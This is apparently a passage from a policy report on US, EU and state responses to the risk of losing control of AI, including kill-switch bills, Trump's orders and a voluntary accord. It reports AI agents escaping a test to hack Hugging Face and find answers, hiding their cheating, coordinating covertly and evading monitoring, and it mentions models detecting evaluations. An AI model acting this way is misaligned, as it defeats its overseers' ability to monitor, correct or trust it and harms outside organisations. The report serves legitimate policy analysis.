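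Even Clark did not ask for mandatory tests. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, suggested requiring outside checks for some high-risk systems, Clark said it was too early because government and industry had not yet agreed on the tests. He hoped they would within a year.

A House Oversight subcommittee discussed the future of AI in September. Its Republican chairwoman, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said experts disagreed about whether human-level AI was years away, decades away, or possible at all. According to the House Oversight Committee's *SHAPING TOMORROW* (2025), the economist Samuel Hammond told her that every leading American AI company was explicitly trying to build superintelligence and that their leaders were "deadly serious".

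### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Their 2023 licensing framework had never become a bill, and it had no clause about an AI system acting against its developer. The new bill defines both a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior". Scheming means deceiving the people in charge by, for example, hiding abilities or undermining a shutdown mechanism.

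The bill would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order had used the same threshold but only required companies to report models above it. Developers would have to take part in the testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

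However, the bill only requires developers to take part in the tests, so a company could release a model even after the tests showed that it schemes. The sponsors wanted to gather evidence before setting permanent rules. The energy secretary would have to recommend an oversight system to Congress within 360 days, and the programme would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

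The definition of loss of control is very broad. It includes any system that "deviates from rules" set by its designers or operators, which could cover a chatbot that answers in English after being told to use French. This breadth matters less in a bill for collecting data than in one for shutting systems down.

Hawley had left loss of control off the list of harms he read out in May 2023, so the bill suggests he had learned something since, though it doesn't show how much weight he gave that risk. His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) presents the bill as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, and that was still the latest action listed on Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, in June 2026.

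### What OpenAI disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one. The company had been running an internal test of its models' hacking skills that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

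Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked.

OpenAI had told the models to hack, so the hacking alone is weak evidence of misalignment. But nobody had told them to leave the test, attack a real company or conceal what they had done.

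The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* later reported that the models had also taken over a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system caught this, and two outside researchers found it by searching the internet. In September, six research groups said the agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites that OpenAI had not disclosed. Several bills in Congress rely on companies to report incidents, which does not help when a company fails to notice one.

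### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Moran had asked the China committee's witnesses about red lines a year before the bill. Their draft is dated 13 July, so they wrote it before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

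The BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported that no rule required American companies to keep a way to switch off their systems. Clark told the BBC in June 2026 that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. First, the secretary would have to determine that one of four things had happened:

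- Somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurred, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

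The last of these sets a much lower threshold than the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. The lower threshold makes sense because an order to shut down a system is of little use once nobody can carry it out.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system. For a company at that minimum, 25 days of defiance could cost a year's revenue from the system.

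The bill might not have covered the breach at Hugging Face. All four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Coverage is also uncertain because the bill applies to companies that offer a system to outside customers, and one of the models involved was unreleased, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted. The sponsors had a reason to exempt testing, since companies might test less if a model's misbehavior in a test could lead to a shutdown. But they could keep the exemption and still cover any model that escapes its test environment.

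Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

### Letters, a briefing and a proposed ban

Congress did little about the breach in August. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Two days later, senators from both parties wrote to Altman. Hawley, who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation into the breach and "other incidents of AI models going rogue". Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed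 to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had already investigated the incident extensively and published a detailed report.

Chuck Schumer, now the Senate's minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted it to cover frontier model testing, as well as China's access to chips and the use of AI in cyberattacks.

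Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, organised a briefing on 16 September. He invited Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web reported that nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak, and contrasted this with Schumer's forums in 2023. The contrast is a little unfair to Schumer, whose forum on doomsday risks had included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Like those forums, the briefing was private, so it is hard to know how the senators reacted.

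On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

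Sanders asked whether "we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill.

The proposed ban could cover much more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models have shown that capacity in tests, so the bill, read literally, might outlaw some that companies already sell, although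 Casar said it would not pause all AI.

Some people who worry about losing control of AI thought Sanders and Casar's bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill tells the government to seek one but would not delay the domestic pause until one is reached.

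### The "rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. He said he was unsure whether AI would ever cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. The heads of leading AI companies were visiting President Trump that day, and Hawley accused them of saying that their product was out of control and then denying responsibility for it. He also objected to their request for an antitrust exemption in a national AI law.

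His witnesses were more worried than he was, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and later led the work on *AI 2027*, said AI now wrote almost all of the leading companies' code. He expected future swarms of agents to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He asked Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they use to keep AI under control.

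Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that models increasingly detect when people are testing them. He wanted companies to give independent researchers the same access that employees have throughout a model's development. This would address the gap in the Kill Switch Act by letting outsiders monitor models before release.

Hawley preferred to make companies pay for the damage. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, planned a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents commit hacking. The bill resembles his 2023 suggestion that people should be able to sue AI companies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested letting victims sue under the existing law against computer fraud. He also wanted developers to be liable for deaths and serious injuries from AI-related cyber incidents even if they had not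 been careless.

Liability has a political advantage, since a senator can support it without believing that AI might kill everyone. It could also make companies more careful about breaches like the one at Hugging Face. But it is a poor remedy for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe and it might leave no one alive to sue.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

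None of the main proposals had become law by early December.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Energy Department tests powerful models; no release without taking part | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
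| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Federal oversight of frontier AI; limits on new state rules | Introduced in the House; Trahan outlined changes in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | Unveiled in September 2026, without a bill number |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack | Plans announced around 1 October 2026 |

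House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposed emergency legislation. "We will lose the race to China," he told CNN in September, as quoted in eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). He thought Congress should avoid panic, treat AI as it had treated earlier technologies, and meet the heads of the AI companies. Another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, wanted a special session on AI. President Trump also resisted new rules.

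Johnson's argument is much stronger against Sanders's pause than against the Kill Switch Act, which would barely slow a company whose systems stay under control. His appeal to earlier technologies is less reassuring. In 2025, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, reminded the China committee that Congress was only beginning to recognize the dangers of social media, 20 years after its invention.

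Supporters of regulation also disagreed with each other about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Lieu accepted that federal rules could override weaker state laws, but he opposed any bill that stopped states from going further. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger protections, though she had not yet published new text. OpenAI had also changed its position, asking Congress in September for mandatory national safety rules. According to The Next Web, the company said it already met the requirements it proposed.

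On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that nobody could safely release their most powerful models. Several Democratic senators responded by demanding action, and *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected their demands. Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted independent examiners inside the companies, and Sanders repeated his call for a pause. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year.

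Lieu hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the session. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on 18 November House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest leadership post.

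## How has the Trump administration treated the warning?

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, President Trump signed one of his own. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* made it national policy to maintain and extend America's global dominance in AI. Trump told agencies to undo anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this goal, and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve it. The order did not mention AI systems escaping human control. Vice President Vance presented the same priorities at the Paris summit less than three weeks later.

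The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Most of it is about cutting regulation, building data centres and power supplies, and selling American AI abroad. But in one passage the White House conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to trust in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack.

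The plan went further in this respect than the Senate's bipartisan roadmap of 2024, whose recommendations did not mention alignment research. The White House's stated reason was that a commander will not rely on a system that behaves unpredictably. The motive matters little if the research gets done, but the plan only made recommendations and provided no money. Its proposals for testing frontier models focused on cyberattacks and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, which are mainly dangers of misuse.

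### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that seemed able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about it. The White House then began planning a directive on AI and cybersecurity.

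In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine their new models before release. The reviews would cover cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, would conduct them.

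Trump was due to sign the directive on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He signed a revised version 12 days later without a ceremony. It gave the government up to 30 days, instead of 90, to review a model, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

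The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review can therefore start well before a public release. But developers can decline to take part, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licence or any other compulsory approval.

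Hacking is the only ability that decides whether a model is covered. A system that escaped its developer's servers would probably need to be good at hacking, so the test could give officials some useful warning. But it doesn't measure whether a model would hack without being asked. Trump's order left out the evasion of human control, which Biden's order had listed alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

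The order's other measures also treat AI as something that people use against computers. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who breaks into a computer with AI, including by "employing AI agents". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks later, nobody had told them to attack it, so a prosecutor might have struggled to find anyone who intended the crime. The most useful part of the order for addressing loss of control may be the clearinghouse it set up to find and fix software flaws, because better-defended computers are also harder for an escaped AI agent to break into.

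Even this light arrangement worried some people who dislike regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but thought it gave the NSA's director too much discretion. He feared the government could use the order against companies it was in disputes with, such as Anthropic. The White House had anticipated part of this complaint, posting that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

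### The memorandum three days later

Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies on 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It replaced an October 2024 memorandum in which Biden asked the US AI Safety Institute to test whether frontier models could carry out malicious acts on their own. Trump's version contains no such request. Its main purpose is to get the newest models to soldiers and spies "without delay".

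However, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says more about control than the order signed that week. It requires all AI that the security agencies adopt to be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. The agencies must also prioritise research on both, if Congress funds it.

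If read strictly, these requirements would stop the agencies from using any frontier model. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Trump's officials are unlikely to read the memorandum that way, since it also requires them to buy such models faster. They will probably treat steerability as a goal rather than a strict requirement, and much depends on the testing standards that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until early October to write.

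The memorandum is more forceful about a different loss of control, in which a company takes a system away from the government. It requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* connects this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk.

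A government has good reason not to want a supplier switching off its equipment in wartime. But the developer may be the first to notice that a model is misbehaving, and the clause could slow the developer's attempt to intervene. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the aim as giving the military the "most secure and most reliable AI in the world". He did not mention this drawback in that remark. Later, in September, he opposed new global governance of AI at the UN Security Council.

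### After the OpenAI incident

When OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Reuters reported that the White House was monitoring the incident. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

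Trump had ordered the framework in June, with a deadline of 1 August, so the agencies would have had to produce it even without the breach by OpenAI's agents.

People who studied the breach disagreed about what sort of problem it was. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) looked for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. They wrote that the safety researchers largely saw a crisis of alignment. The administration's existing measures fit the view that the breach was mainly a security failure.

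### What Trump said about the danger

Trump spoke about the warning repeatedly in September, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had brought it to a much wider public and Dario Amodei had urged companies to slow down. At a golf tournament in Ireland on 13 September, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). His other main argument was about China: "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Bolt 2026, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*).

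By 15 September Trump was calling the risks a hoax and describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy". He also said that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The two claims are hard to reconcile, since a hoax would require no guardrail. He called himself "the Hoax Buster", and on 21 September he mocked people who had predicted that "We'll all be dead", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

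Trump mostly attacked the people who gave the warning rather than explaining why an AI system could not escape. His remarks are also weaker evidence of disbelief than they seem, because a president defending data centres seven weeks before midterm elections had reasons to mock the warning whatever he thought in private. The cancelled signing in May is better evidence of his priorities, because nobody was attacking him over AI extinction that day and he still turned down a voluntary review on the grounds that it might reduce America's lead.

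Some Republicans wanted Trump to do more. On 24 September, Todd Young of Indiana, one of the four senators who organised the 2023 forums, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to arrange formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Young was worried about AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and electric grids.

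### The voluntary accord

On 29 September, eight days after joking about the end of the world, Trump hosted leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the White House and signed a safety agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. That day he also ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", which will make it harder to discuss rules for superintelligence as researchers define it.

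The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
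- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or gain access to computer systems "in unintended ways". OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta had also disclosed an incident.

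This document addressed loss of control more directly than any other Trump had signed. It names alignment and covers training, whereas the 2023 promises to the White House covered only major public releases. It also addresses misuse by requiring the controls to cover biological and chemical threats.

But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had also signed, called it only "a start". According to the text, the measures might eventually become law.

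Political pressure best explains the timing of the signing. In the three weeks before it, senators from both parties had questioned OpenAI, Sanders and Casar had proposed to ban superintelligence, and Sam Altman had told the Security Council that humanity could lose control of the future. Trump needed a response other than regulation. The companies also had reason to want one, because a promise they helped to shape was much less threatening to them than a ban.

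The usefulness of the accord's audits could depend heavily on who does them. Patrick Sullivan, who audits technology companies, argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, because careless firms will otherwise undercut careful ones. He would benefit from such rules, but his concern is reasonable, since a company that can choose its own auditor, with no standard for the work, will be tempted to choose a lenient one.

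### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), the task force's job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World". It will also consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) adds that it is supposed to prevent overregulation.

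The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders did not discuss new laws or rules. Although the president had called AI's risks a hoax, they asked his science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability".

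The leaders also warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will lead a group working on the accord.

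It is not yet clear what would happen to a company that reported late. The task force is concentrating on existing law, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). Ferguson's commission can already take action against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised outside audits and then skipped them. But existing law would do little about a company that kept all its promises and still trained a model it could not control.

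Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton knows that model well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. American stockbrokers answer to an industry body that can fine them or expel them from the business. This system works partly because Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers and the commission supervises the body. If membership in an AI industry body were voluntary, a company could leave it.

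### The NSA's request

In the administration's most striking reported attempt to slow AI research, which was unrelated to the accord, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg described the request in early December 2026 in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, a summary of New York Times reporting. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

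The request addresses the danger of misuse, because criminals and foreign spies could use such findings to read other people's secrets. The NSA may also have wanted to keep a valuable discovery to itself, since its work includes breaking codes. Still, security officials were apparently willing to ask American companies to stop a line of research over a danger they have studied for decades, regardless of the effect on the race with China. The White House had made no comparable request about training models that might escape control.

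### The case for leaving it to the companies

The administration's reasoning is better than Trump's posts suggest. If Chinese developers are close behind, an American pause would delay dangerous AI only briefly and might give the lead to a government that the June memorandum accuses of using AI with little regard for human oversight. America would then be no better protected from the most powerful systems and would have less influence over how they behave.

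There is also a reasonable argument for waiting to write rules. Nobody has an agreed test for whether a model would try to escape, so a law passed today could force companies to spend years satisfying the wrong test. The companies have the models, the computers and most of the experts. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House fact sheet for the June order, says that government should "partner with innovators" and contrasts this with Biden's "top-down" approach. Partnership can also be quick. Six companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while Congress had not passed any of its main bills by December.

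The argument about China depends on the assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If researchers are right that control could fail, an uncontrolled American system would be about as dangerous to Americans as an uncontrolled Chinese one, and building it first would only bring the danger sooner. The race is a good reason for the United States not to stop development alone, but a much weaker reason to avoid compulsory tests or incident reports, which would delay the leading companies only slightly.

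Self-policing also depends on companies listening to their own staff. On the day of the accord, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. An independent board committee might have heard those warnings, but the company would still have decided what to do about them. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, reported that same week, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a danger the president had told voters was a hoax. Lawyers include such warnings partly to prevent lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what executives believe.

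Senator Mark Warner welcomed the June order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Trump had restored only part of it, bringing back early access to models with strong hacking skills but not the requirement to report tests for self-replication.

Michael's reporting system could fill some of that gap if companies use it honestly. But he is an official at the Pentagon, which has spent much of the year fighting Anthropic. Companies that expect the government to use their disclosures against them have good reason to report as little as they can.

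## Where has loss of control been written into law?

The European Union and three American states have gone further than the White House accord by passing binding laws that refer to AI systems escaping human control.

### The European Union

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament. She also proposed a scientific panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change. The Commission had already proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, well before the speech. That proposal mainly covered uses of AI such as hiring and policing, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

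The final Act, adopted in 2024, borrowed its language on control from the Bletchley summit. Recital 110 notes that international approaches have identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

This wording has little legal force, because a recital explains a law without imposing duties. The duties are in Article 55, which does not mention control. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, companies must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models, secure those models, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

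The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always assess, according to CSET. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the code's safety chapter. If a company finds one of the four risks unacceptable, it must keep adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable. Companies must also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

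But the code's chairs call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Although it names loss of control, it does not bind companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025. Article 55 still binds Meta. It does not name loss of control, but a company that had ignored that risk entirely would find it hard to persuade the Commission that it had assessed its systemic risks.

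Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. The Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission start imposing fines a year later.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

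In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to have a way of shutting down a very large model in place before training began. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

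The bill's list of critical harms included serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, but it did not name loss of control. The bill's definition of a safety incident came closer to doing so. Developers would have had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", or the escape of its weights, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

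The shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, so it did not cover a copy that had escaped. Cloud-computing companies would also have needed a way to cut off customers, but only customers using enough computing power to train a very large model, which is far more than an escaped copy would need to run.

OpenAI opposed the bill, despite Altman's earlier support for licensing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting.

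The complaint about settings has the same weakness as IBM's advice to regulate uses rather than models. His point about smaller models is stronger, but he soon abandoned it.

### SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference from SB 1047 is that it requires much less of large companies. It also focuses on them even more, since most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

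The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names the danger openly. Its findings list "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, if the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
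- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- succeeds in "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks, and follow it. The framework must cover models they use only in-house, including the risk that a model gets round "oversight mechanisms". Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

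Each company sets its own risk thresholds, and the state cannot block a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which a company at the revenue threshold takes in within a day. Breaking its own published framework counts as a violation, so a company's voluntary promises become enforceable, which also gives it a reason to promise less.

### New York and Illinois

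New York's legislature at first passed a much tougher bill. The version reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

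The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the clause on evading control. It drops the ban on deployment and cuts the maximum fines by 90%. It keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules.

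Newsom and Hochul both signed laws that name loss of control, but neither accepted a rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Such a rule would have cost companies far more than publishing a document.

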